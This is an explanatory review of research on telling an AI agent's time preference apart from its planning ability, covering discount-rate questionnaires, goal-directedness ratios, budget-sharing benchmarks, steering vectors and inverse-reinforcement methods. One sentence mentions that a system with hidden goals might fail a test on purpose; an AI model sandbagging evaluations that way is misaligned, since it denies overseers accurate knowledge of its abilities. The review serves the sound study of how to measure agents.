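Gemini 3 Pro Preview's implied discount rate was about three times GPT-5 mini's. Both models could apply an interest rate almost perfectly when told which one to use, so bad arithmetic can't explain the difference. But the rate may still not be a pure time preference. Gemini 3 Pro Preview was especially impatient over one month, and Fish and colleagues point out that this would make sense if it expected waiting to involve extra trouble or cost. The models were also choosing for a user, and most of the rates look like returns a user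 might get on savings. A model could have been applying such a return rather than a preference of its own.

Adding one of 36 names for the user hardly changed the results. In the six models tested this way, the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variation. This result is reassuring, but the test was mild because a user's name gives a model little reason to choose differently. Deadlines, roles and the order of the options had much larger effects in the studies described earlier.

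The patience test consists of single questions, which is its main limitation for separating patience from planning. A high competency score shows that a model can compare two dated payments, but not that it can plan over many steps. GPT-4o scored 0.98 on competency in this test, but in the same paper it scored 3.2 out of 100 on the hard version of a scheduling task, where an agent has 100 attempts to find a workable match between 50 workers and 50 jobs. A random assignment would score 0 on average.

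The method can handle longer tasks. In another litmus test, an agent assigns jobs to four workers over 30 rounds and has to balance company revenue against equal pay. Fish and colleagues measured competency by running the same task with only one of the two goals. An experimenter could do the same for patience by letting the agent choose freely between early and late rewards in one set of runs and telling it to maximize the undiscounted total reward in another.

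The equal-pay test also shows that a competent agent may have no single tendency to measure, so competency isn't enough without reliability. Claude 4.1 Opus scored 0.97 on competency but only 0.65 on reliability, because it leaned strongly toward revenue in some runs and toward equality in others.

### How much of its skill an agent uses

A model can have a skill and still not use it fully in a longer task. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure this with a single ratio:

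goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-skill return − random return)

The *full-skill return* is the average return the agent would get if it made full use of its skills. The *random return* is the average it would get by acting at random. An agent scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it uses all its relevant skill, even if that skill is poor.

One of their tasks is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and the agent can measure them as often as it likes, but each measurement is off by about 10%. With five blocks to choose from, two random ones make a tower of 15 cm on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to reach 17 cm but actually builds towers of 16 cm. Its goal-directedness is

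(16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

The model falls 1.5 cm short of the best tower. According to the formula, 0.5 cm of that comes from limited skill and 1 cm from skill that the model had but didn't use.

Everitt and colleagues estimate the full-skill return from subtasks. They first ask the model only to determine the height of one block and record its errors over many attempts. They then simulate an agent that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. Suppose three blocks are really 9, 8 and 7 cm high, and the simulation draws errors of 0, −0.6 and +0.7 cm. The estimates are 9, 7.4 and 7.7 cm, so the simulated agent picks the wrong second block and builds a tower of 16 cm instead of 17. The average over 10,000 such simulations is the full-skill return.

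They tested eight models in March and April 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on this task and three others. Most models did not use their skills fully. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them several times, and continued without doing so. The greater length of the larger task did not explain the drop.

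The ratio shows only that an agent did worse at the stated objective than its skills allowed, which doesn't establish a time preference. Stopping after one measurement looks like impatience, and Everitt and colleagues use that word. They found that the two strongest models carried out a building plan as well inside a larger task as on its own, and they wonder whether models become less impatient when a subtask comes last. But developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which Everitt and colleagues mention as a goal that could compete with careful measurement.

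Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it still scored well below its full-skill return.

### Six problems and one budget

*R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison using olympiad mathematics, competitive programming and abstract puzzles, which are harder than stacking five blocks. It gave each model six problems at once and one shared budget, counted in tokens or, for agents with tools, in actions. The budget was 20% or 80% of what the same model used on such a set without a limit. Each correct answer earned one point, no matter when it came.

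The researchers also ran each problem on its own at several budget levels, five times per level, and used the results to calculate which division of the shared budget would have given the most correct answers. On the tight budget and without tools, DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved an average of 2.34 of six mathematics problems. The best division of the same budget would have given 3.94, so the model scored (3.94 − 2.34)/3.94, or about 41%, below what its solo runs showed it could do. Across six models, the main results include 72 such comparisons, and the model did worse than the calculated best in 71 and equaled it in one.

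Longer prompts explain little of the gap. When two of the models were given all six problems but had to solve only one, they did almost as well as when they were given that problem alone.

The calculated division is a generous benchmark, though, because it uses hindsight, and no agent knows in advance which problems it will solve at which budget. The calculation also benefits from luck. If a model has a 50% chance of solving a problem at each of four budget levels, there is a 56% chance that it succeeds in at least four of five attempts at one or more of those levels, and the calculation can then use that level. Wang, Ma and colleagues describe the result as a diagnostic rather than something an agent could achieve.

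Other results don't depend on hindsight. The researchers randomized the order of the problems, but models without tools always did worse on the last problem than on the first, at both budget levels. They apparently spent the budget in the order the problems appeared. In another experiment, a rule made agents try every problem once before taking a second action on any of them. On the tight budget, this raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's programming score from 2.60 to 4.10 and also helped the two other models tested. The models had not changed, so part of the original shortfall must have come from how they divided the budget. The rule helped less in the other subjects and sometimes did harm.

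On the looser budget, four of the six models with tools missed problems they had solved alone most often because they stopped after making some progress. This accounted for 67% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's classified misses. Stopping early here more likely reflects poor judgment about which problems deserved more work than impatience, though an observer could easily confuse the two. An early answer earned no more than a late one, and the agents could see how many actions they had left.

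### When separate skills don't add up

Dividing a budget is a skill that a test of single problems doesn't measure. The same objection applies to Everitt and colleagues' method. An agent might be good at measuring blocks and stacking them but not realize that it should measure them first. It would then score low on goal-directedness when it actually lacked planning competence.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this, and they checked the models' written reasoning, which nearly always contained the right general approach. But in three of the four tasks, they had to hint to the models that their first arrangement might not be the best. The method is therefore most convincing when the steps combine in an obvious way, which they don't in many of the tasks where planning matters most.

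An experimenter could test the missing skill directly. For shared budgets, the experimenter could give the model its own success rates for each problem and ask it to divide the budget as a written exercise. If it divides the budget well there but badly during the contest, it can do the calculation and something else is causing the bad division.

A general measure of ability cannot replace such a test. Wang, Ma and colleagues compared their results with an index that combines more than 50 benchmarks and found that models with similar overall ability could differ widely in how much they lost under a shared budget. The comparison covers only six models, and some budgets were extreme. GPT-5.5's tight budget for mathematics was about 38 tokens per problem, which allows hardly any reasoning.

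Another objection is that a competence test gives only a lower bound, because an agent might do better with a clearer prompt, more room to reason or more reason to try. In the tower example, if the subtask led us to estimate the model's full-skill return at 16 cm instead of 17, its goal-directedness would come out as 1 and it would seem to be doing its best. Everitt and colleagues assume that short subtasks need less motivation than long tasks, which is plausible but would be wrong for an agent that took only the long task seriously.

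In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) mention the more worrying possibility that a system with hidden goals might fail a test on purpose.

Passing a planning test is more informative than failing one. If an agent reliably solves a planning problem and then takes 6 points instead of 10 in an equally difficult task, inability probably doesn't explain the choice. If it fails the planning problem, it may lack the skill, or the test may not have brought the skill out. A pass is weaker evidence of competence if the test gave the agent help that it didn't have in the main task, such as more tokens for reasoning.

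### Questions that need no planning

An experimenter can try to make planning competence unnecessary instead of measuring it. One way is to look only at the final round of a game, when there is no future left to plan for. A simpler way is to ask the agent a single question, a choice between two rewards that states the amount and date of each.

The 27-item questionnaire that Rios-Sialer and colleagues gave to language models holds planning competence fixed. Researchers score it by fitting a hyperbolic discount curve, in which a payment loses half its value after 1/k days and a higher k means steeper discounting. People in the comparison group had a k of about 0.013, so a payment lost half its value for them in about 77 days. The Qwen3 models had values below 0.005, which puts the halving time above 200 days. The models in the job-search study seemed far less patient than either group. Even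 at a discount factor of 0.8 a day, the top of their range, a payment loses half its value in about three days. Planning errors would make the job-search models look less patient, but they may not explain the whole difference because the studies used different models.

However, one-shot questions don't all give the same answer. A k that is three to eight times lower than people's would reduce the value of a payment by about 37% to 61% over a year, if the formula holds for that long. In *EconEvals* the loss was only about 4% to 11%. Neither test needs much planning, so something else must explain the gap. The tests used different models and gave them different roles. In the questionnaire, a model answered as a person with a job, while in *EconEvals* it chose for a user. The prompt still influences the answer even when the question needs no planning.

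Some models don't answer consistently enough to have a discount factor. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on required less compensation for longer delays. It behaved a little like someone who would trade $100 today for $110 in a month but would settle for $105 in a year. The larger Qwen3-8B required more for longer delays, as discounting implies, although it hardly discounted over short ones.

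Comparing amounts and delays is evidently a skill too, and a small model may lack it. A one-shot question therefore reduces the competence an agent needs but doesn't eliminate it. The question is best asked alongside a competency test like that of Fish and colleagues, though even then it measures only a stated preference.

### Changing the preference inside one model

The earlier comparison of greedy choice and lookahead kept the language model the same and changed the planner. An experimenter can instead try to change a model's time preference while leaving its planning alone. The usual tool is a *steering vector*, called a control vector in the job-search study.

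Mráz and Shenk (2026), in *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, made a vector for steering Qwen3-32B's preference between the short and long term. They used 400 questions, each with a short-term and a long-term answer. For a question about a project's roadmap, one answer covered the next 30 days and the other covered the next ten years. They averaged the model's internal states over each kind of answer and subtracted the short-term average from the long-term one. Adding the resulting vector to the model's internal states should make it more future-oriented, and subtracting the vector should make it less so.

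They then asked the model whether a user should take one amount now or another later, with delays from one hour to ten years. They had not used any of these questions to make the vector. The table shows the effect of strong steering at one layer. The middle column is a geometric mean over all the delays.

| Steering | Later amount needed to match $100 now | Share of answers choosing the later amount |
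|---|---|---|
| Toward the short term | $834 | 36.3% |
| None | $267 | 54.7% |
| Toward the long term | $112 | 80.4% |

Vectors of the same strength in random directions had smaller effects that didn't consistently favor either option, so the vector's direction mattered, not just the disturbance it caused.

Mráz and Shenk also tested planning at different steering strengths, using 180 requests from TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which a model arranges transport, meals, hotels and sights for a trip of several days. Moderate steering toward the long term increased the share of commonsense checks that the plans passed. Steering toward the short term and very strong steering toward the long term both reduced it.

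The vector changed planning performance as well as the preference. In a task with many steps, a model steered toward the short term might take the 6 points because it valued the 10 points less or because it had become worse at finding them. Without the travel test, the whole change would probably have looked like a change in patience.

The travel test is a rather crude measure. Even without steering, almost none of the plans met all the requirements, so Mráz and Shenk had to count individual checks, and they don't know which checks changed. Planning a trip also involves no choice between an early and a late reward. A model steered toward the long term might write more thorough plans without being able to look further ahead.

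It is also unclear what the vector represents. Long-term answers tend to be more abstract and ambitious than short-term ones, and Mráz and Shenk accept that the vector may include such differences. They didn't compare using the vector with telling the model to think long-term. They ran all their tests with written reasoning switched off, so the vector's effect could differ in a model that reasons before it answers.

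Rios-Sialer and colleagues steered a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. The best setting multiplied the odds of a long-term answer relative to a short-term one by about 3.4. At a slightly higher strength, the model's writing got worse, which may indicate a loss of competence but doesn't measure planning. The model often ignored deadlines even before steering, so a change in its choices would be hard to interpret.

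The questions used to make a vector can also cause problems. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) includes a vector for "myopia", made from 250 examples such as a choice between $10 now and $100 in a week. Anyone who takes the $10 purely because of time preference must have a weekly discount factor below 0.1. Few people are that impatient, so the vector may partly represent giving an obviously bad answer.

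A cleaner experiment would begin with a planning task that involves no trade-off over time, such as the star-graph puzzle. The experimenter would run the task at many steering strengths and keep only those that left the score unchanged. At those strengths, the model would then choose between taking 6 now and waiting for 10, in a version where it must work out what waiting will bring. If steering made it switch from waiting to taking the 6, a loss of planning skill would be an unlikely cause. Steering could still have changed how closely the model follows instructions or its estimate of how many steps remain, so those would need separate tests.

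### Does the result depend on the observer?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measure needs a description of the goal and the same behavior fits many descriptions. A mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese or just food, and it might want to eat now or secure a meal for later. The paper concludes that we are measuring how well a system fits the observer's model of it, not a property of the system alone.

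In the tower task, a model that measures each block once might score 0.5 if its goal is the tallest tower, but close to 1 if its goal is a decent tower in as few steps as possible. An observer can't tell from the behavior alone which goal the model has. Armstrong and Mindermann identified much the same difficulty for rewards and planners.

The objection is weaker when the experimenter states the objective. The ratio then measures only how much of its skill an agent applied to the goal it was given, and Everitt and colleagues claim no more than that. The finding that models measure less in a larger task also doesn't depend on any deep theory of goals. Rajcic and Søgaard grant that this method could in principle separate ability from goals, and they don't object to such measures as practical tools if researchers make the assumptions clear. But their criticism limits what we can infer about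 patience from a low score, because a wish to finish soon would lower the score in the same way as a time preference.

They also doubt that looking inside a system will settle what its goal is. In one experiment, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier could not tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. This is weak evidence against methods like steering, because those methods use a model's internal states during a task rather than its weights.

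To address competence more directly, Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B navigate a grid with walls, and trained classifiers on its internal states to identify where it represented itself and the goal, and which moves it planned next. This internal map was only approximate, but the model's actions were broadly consistent with it. An experimenter can therefore judge a move against the agent's map as well as the real grid, and attribute a wrong turn that makes sense on that map to a failure of knowledge rather than indifference to the goal.

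The same approach might show how many steps an agent represents as remaining, or whether it represents the later payoff at all. The result would depend on when the experimenter examined the agent's internal states. Before GPT-OSS-20B reasoned in writing, its internal states contained more information about plans several moves long. Afterward, they mostly contained information about the next move, so an experimenter who examined them only then could underestimate how far ahead the model had planned.

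## Can preference and planning be estimated together?

Testing competence separately requires extra tasks, and an agent may plan differently in a test than in the task that matters. A researcher can instead model how the agent chooses, with some parameters for its preferences and others for its planning, and find the values that best fit its behavior in the task itself. The impossibility results described earlier still apply, because the model has to assume a good deal about how the agent plans. If those assumptions are roughly right, choices in enough different situations can carry information about both preferences and planning.

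### A walk past a donut shop

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) tried to estimate both together for simulated agents choosing where to eat. One agent heads for a vegetarian cafe but stops at a donut shop on the way, although another branch of the same shop was closer to where it started. A perfect planner wouldn't do this, because it would go to the closer branch if it wanted donuts and keep walking if it preferred the cafe.

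Evans and colleagues consider many possible agents, each with its own values for the restaurants, beliefs about which ones are open, degree of randomness and hyperbolic discount rate, which can be zero. A program calculates how likely each agent would have been to take the observed route, then uses Bayes' rule to find the probability of each explanation. If the agent knows which restaurants are open, the inferred explanation is that it either chose very randomly or discounted without foreseeing its own change of mind. A discounter that took this route must value the cafe more than donuts, but not by enough to resist a donut close at hand.

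Allowing for ignorance changes the answer, because the agent may not have known that the closer branch was open, or it may like the second branch better. These explanations ranked above temptation, which explains the route only if the restaurants' values fall within a narrow range. People who wrote their own explanations of the route favored similar ones.

In another example, an agent ate donuts on two days out of three, and the program still assigned a 59% probability to it preferring the cafe. Of 50 people who saw the same three days, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. Evans and colleagues count this as support for the method, but the support is weak because the people were split almost evenly and their intuitions can't establish what an imaginary agent wants. The 59% also depends on the probability the program assigned to random behavior before it received any data.

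If an agent takes 6 points now over 10 in three steps, strong discounting and short lookahead predict the choice equally well, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between them. Observing more choices helps only if the two explanations predict different actions in some cases. Skalse and Abate point out that work such as Evans and colleagues' doesn't formally establish how much an observer can identify from the behavior.

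### Estimating how far an agent looks ahead

The agents in the donut example can misjudge the world and their future selves, but there is no limit on how far ahead they can plan. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) adds a limit on how long an agent searches before it acts, and estimates this limit, the *inference budget*, along with the agent's goals.

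They illustrate the idea with an agent in a maze that prefers an orange star to a blue one when both are easy to reach. When the maze makes the orange star harder to find, without making the best route to it any worse, the agent goes to the blue one. Discounting can't explain the switch if the delay is the same. Varying difficulty while holding delay fixed is a good way to separate patience from planning competence, but few of the experiments described so far do this.

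To test the method, Jacob and colleagues simulated agents that searched 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 steps ahead in mazes with five exits of different value. The method recovered the number of steps each agent searched almost perfectly, while a standard model that treats every mistake as random noise did not clearly distinguish the agents. But the method predicted only 44% of moves correctly (compared with 20% for the noise model), and Jacob and colleagues attribute the errors to wrong estimates of what the exits were worth. A method can therefore get an agent's planning right and its preferences wrong. The test was also easy, because the agents followed exactly the search procedure the method assumed.

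With human chess players, they assumed that everyone wanted to win instead of inferring goals. They learned how good positions were from about 6 million moves and estimated only the budgets. The budgets rose with a player's rating and with the time allowed for a move, as expected. But the model predicted 44.2% of moves, only slightly more than the alternatives. A rival that varied a different part of the search predicted 43.6% to 43.8%, and a model with no search predicted 42.1%, so very different accounts of how people plan can fit their moves almost equally well.

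*Monte Carlo Planning method estimates planning horizons during interactive social exchange* (Hula, Montague and Dayan, 2015) estimated preferences and lookahead depth together in a trust game. In each of ten rounds, an investor gets 20 units and sends some to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee decides how much to return. The model gives each player a level of guilt about earning more than the partner, a level of reasoning about the partner's thoughts, and a lookahead depth of 0, 2 or 7 rounds.

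The model fixes the discount factor at 1, so it would probably assign a shallow planning depth to a player who looked far ahead but cared little about later rounds. Hula and colleagues write that the estimated depth captures "cognitive limitations or impulsive behaviour". An experimenter studying patience needs to distinguish these two causes.

A *recovery test* also checked whether the method could identify the known settings of simulated players. It recovered guilt reliably. Its most common error was to classify an investor who looked seven rounds ahead as looking only two ahead when the trustee was shortsighted. Farsighted investors gain no advantage against such a partner, so they play like shortsighted ones.

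The same problem affects the results for people. Among 195 real pairs, healthy investors seemed to look less far ahead with a trustee who had borderline personality disorder than with an anonymous healthy trustee. Hula and colleagues suggest that investors may really plan less with an erratic partner. Alternatively, the investors may have planned as usual without it affecting their choices.

Watching agents with different discount factors can help, at least in theory. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that an observer can recover rewards up to a constant by watching agents pursue the same rewards under two different discount factors, provided that the agents' choices are random in a particular way. But the observer has to know both discount factors. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) finds that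 when the discount factors are unknown, simple extensions of a standard method can wrongly assign every agent the same discount factor.

### The Preference-Behavior Model

Abels and colleagues went further in October 2026 with the Preference-Behavior Model, which gives language models both a discount factor and a separate tendency not to look ahead. They fitted it to three games. In each round, a language model and a scripted partner got 10 tokens each and chose a number from 0 to 10:

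- In the *public goods game*, the number is a contribution that costs the giver something and benefits the partner.
- In the *collective-risk game*, contributions below a joint threshold may lead to a loss for both players.
- In the *common-pool game*, the number is the effort each player puts into harvesting a shared stock, which can collapse.

Choices also affected an environmental score, which the players couldn't spend. The preference model calculates the utility of an outcome from the agent's own payoff, the partner's payoff, the gap between the two payoffs and the environmental score, each with its own weight.

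To predict a choice, the Preference-Behavior Model values each action a in two ways:

q_full(a) = expected change in utility this round + δ × expected value of the best continuation

q_one(a) = expected change in utility this round

It turns each set of values into probabilities, with R(a) = 1 if a repeats the agent's previous action and 0 otherwise:

p(a) ∝ exp(βq(a) + bR(a))

Finally, it mixes the results:

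P(a) = (1 − ε) × [(1 − ω) p_full(a) + ω p_one(a)] + ε/11

The five parameters stand for different ways of departing from perfect planning:

- δ is the discount factor.
- ω is the probability that the agent plans only one step ahead on a given decision.
- β is precision, meaning how reliably the agent picks actions with higher values.
- b is a bias toward repeating the previous action, or against it if b is negative.
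- ε is the lapse rate, the probability that the agent picks one of the eleven actions at random.

If δ = 0, the best continuation has no weight, so q_full and q_one are equal and ω has no effect. An agent that gives later rounds no weight (δ = 0) therefore acts exactly like one that never considers them (ω = 1), and no amount of data from these games could distinguish the two.

Less extreme agents differ, but only across several decisions. Suppose an agent with very high precision repeatedly chooses between 6 points now and a payoff in three steps. The table shows how often three such agents would wait.

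| Later payoff | Discounting (δ = 0.8) | One-step planning on 30% of decisions (ω = 0.3) | Lapses on 60% of decisions (ε = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 10 | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 12 | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| 100 | 100% | 70% | 70% |

The discounter switches to waiting once the later payoff is large enough. The occasional one-step planner takes the 6 just as often when the later payoff is 100 as when it is 10. Its behavior differs from that of the agent that lapses only when waiting is a mistake, so an experimenter who left out the payoff of 5 couldn't tell those two apart. Lower precision would make all these patterns harder to distinguish, because a noisy discounter would sometimes wait for 10 and sometimes refuse 12.

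The model has no parameter for an agent that always looks exactly two steps ahead, or for one with a wrong belief about the horizon. It assumes the agent knows how many rounds remain, which the prompt stated. If an agent ignored or misread that number, the effect would show up in the estimate of some other parameter, perhaps δ.

### Patience or generosity?

In these games, discounting can also look like a preference about other people. Suppose that each token contributed in the public goods game returns 0.6 tokens to the giver and 0.8 to the partner, and that the partner copies the agent's previous contribution. For each token it contributes, the agent then loses 0.4 tokens now and gains 0.8 in the next round. An agent that cares only about its own payoff should contribute if 0.8δ > 0.4, or δ > 0.5. A one-step planner that puts more than a third of its weight on the partner's payoff should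 contribute too.

A partner that always contributes the same amount removes the reason to contribute for the sake of the next round, so it separates these agents. Abels and colleagues included both kinds of partner, among others. They varied the payoffs, the partner's rule and the number of rounds (one to five) across 500 scenarios for each game. The prompt always disclosed the partner's rule, which is a strength of the design because neither the agent nor the researchers have to guess how the partner will respond.

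The variation helps less in estimating δ than the number of scenarios suggests. One-round games contain no information about δ. The public goods and collective-risk games also contain none when the partner's contribution is fixed and the agent doesn't mind a payoff gap, because the agent's choice then has no effect on later rounds.

The estimate reflects the researchers' starting assumptions when the data don't provide enough information to determine it. Abels and colleagues used a starting distribution for δ that favors high values, with a median of about 0.84. A fitted value near 0.84 could therefore reflect either mild discounting or a lack of information in the data.

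### How well the model predicts

Abels and colleagues tested three open-weight models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) without a persona and with each of 24 personas that described different priorities. For each combination of model, persona and game, they fitted the parameters on three quarters of the scenarios and predicted choices in the rest.

The full model generally predicted better than a perfect planner with the preferences described in the persona. It also did better than a version that kept those preferences and fitted only the planning and choice parameters, and better than one that fitted the preferences but assumed nearly perfect planning. Estimating preferences and estimating planning therefore each seem to improve the predictions.

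This comparison provides limited evidence about planning because the version with nearly perfect planning removes discounting, one-step planning, repetition, lapses and imprecision all at once. Most of the gain could come from allowing some randomness, since a model that predicts a single action with near certainty does very badly whenever the agent does anything else. Testing whether discounting or one-step planning matters would require removing each on its own and measuring how much worse the predictions become.

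The paper and its supplement report no fitted values for δ or ω, and no test of whether the method can recover known values of either parameter. So although the model contains a discount factor, the study doesn't show how patient these language models are.

The personas do provide a partial check on the other preferences. The estimated weights correlated with those the personas described, at 0.87 to 0.92 depending on the game, but there were large exceptions. A persona that cared only about the environment should have had an environmental weight of 1, and its average estimate was 0.99 in the collective-risk game but only 0.42 in the common-pool game. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions, the games or the assumed model could explain such differences.

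No persona described a level of patience. Adding a discount factor to the prompt, as Keppo and colleagues did with their sellers, would allow a similar check for δ. If the estimates were similar for agents told to use 0.5 and agents told to use 0.95, either the agents had ignored the instruction or the method couldn't detect the difference. Testing the method on simulated agents with known values of δ would show which was more likely.

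The fitted models also carried over to other games. Abels and colleagues took all the parameters fitted in one game, recalculated the values of actions under another game's rules and predicted choices there without refitting. In most comparisons, these predictions were at least as accurate as those of a perfect planner with the persona's preferences. The exceptions were Qwen's choices in the common-pool game and Muse's choices in the public goods game when the parameters came from the common-pool game. Parameters from the collective-risk game gave the best predictions for the other two games.

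Successful transfer is evidence that the fit captured something stable about an agent and not just the details of one game. It doesn't show whether the stable part was the agent's preferences or its planning, because Abels and colleagues transferred both together.

### The final round

Their most useful result for separating preference from planning comes from rounds where planning doesn't matter. The last round of a game has no continuation to value, so q_full and q_one are equal for any δ, and neither discounting nor a failure to look ahead can affect the choice.

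Abels and colleagues gave models without a persona 15 tests, ten established and five new, consisting of one-off choices about money and the environment. They estimated the models' preferences from the answers and used them to predict the same models' choices in the final rounds of games. In the tests, all three models weighted their own payoff and the other person's about equally and gave the environment a high weight. But every model earned more for itself in every game than these preferences predicted. The gap was especially large for Muse and Qwen in the public goods game, where they kept much more than predicted and left their partner with much less.

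Difficulty in planning over several rounds can't explain this gap. The models' social and environmental preferences may really depend on the setting, perhaps because a model tries to win a game but tries to be fair when answering a questionnaire. Or the models may have repeated their previous move in the last round, which the prediction from the tests doesn't allow for. Looking only at one-round games would rule that out. The final round still requires some competence, since an agent has to work out what each contribution will do, but a model that was merely bad at this would be unlikely to err so consistently in its own favor.

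A final round contains no delay, so none of this measures time preference. But the result does make it harder to assume that bad planning explains any gap between a model's stated patience and the discounting in its choices. A model's stated preferences about other people changed with the setting even when planning couldn't matter, and the same could be true of patience.

Final rounds can't show whether planning caused the difference between an agent's choices and its answers to direct questions, because they leave no later reward to wait for. The test needs to keep the delay but remove the need to plan, which an experimenter can do by giving the agent the computed totals. If the agent's choices then matched its answers, planning probably caused the original difference. If they still didn't match, something else about the setting contributed to it.

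### Asking for beliefs before fitting preferences

Abels and colleagues avoided one source of confusion by telling the models how their partners would behave. When an agent has to form its own beliefs, a researcher can ask for them and include the answers in the fit. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) did this with medical decisions in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*. They asked a model how likely a patient was to have a condition, and separately asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer the decision. From the probabilities and decisions, they estimated how heavily the model weighted each kind of error.

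The beliefs matter because the same decision can imply very different preferences. Leaving deferral aside, suppose a model diagnoses a patient with an illness. If it assigns the illness a 50% probability, the diagnosis implies only that it treats a missed illness as worse than a false alarm. If it assigns a 20% probability, the diagnosis implies that it treats a missed illness as more than four times as bad as a false alarm.

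Across four medical problems, the estimated costs matched between 61% and 82% of the decisions of GPT-5 (at two reasoning settings), DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. The costs the models reported for each problem matched only 24% to 58%. The estimated costs had an advantage because Yamin and colleagues chose them to fit the decisions, but the models' descriptions of their own priorities were clearly poor. Noise that shifted the stated probabilities by about 10% changed the typical estimate by at most 2.5%.

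The same approach could work for beliefs about the horizon. Suppose an agent takes 6 points now instead of 10 points in three steps. If it believes the task has a 50% chance of lasting that long, waiting is worth at most 5 points, so its choice is not evidence of a time preference. If it believes the chance is 95%, a perfect planner would take the 6 points only if 9.5γ³ < 6, which requires a discount factor γ below about 0.86.

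Estimates of preference and planning would depend on how the prompt is written. When Yamin and colleagues put a probability into the decision prompt, the models deferred less often, as if they had become more averse to deferring, even when the probability was the model's own earlier estimate. Supplying a belief also changed the apparent preference. A reminder that three steps remain might likewise change how an agent trades off sooner and later payoffs, as well as what it believes.

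It would be safer to ask about the horizon in a separate conversation. Lin and colleagues' method of replaying a record up to a given turn would let the agent report its belief at the moment of choice without the question affecting what it did. The agent might still not use that belief when acting. Some negotiators in Sehgal and colleagues' study made far more deals when told to work out the remaining time, so they may not have estimated it until told to.

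Asking for beliefs also removes only one unknown. The medical decisions took a single step, but in a longer task an agent may correctly report that three steps remain and still look only two ahead. Even if a fit included the agent's stated horizon, telling whether discounting or limited planning explains its choice would again require an assumed model of how the agent plans.

Abels and colleagues note that a low contribution could come from little concern for others, limited planning or discounting, and their method spreads probability over such explanations. But they concede that "joint estimation does not establish a unique separation between preferences and decision-making". Even a precise estimate of ω wouldn't separate the two, because an agent that fails to look ahead on 30% of its decisions makes the same choices as one that always looks ahead but doesn't care about the future on 30%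 of them.
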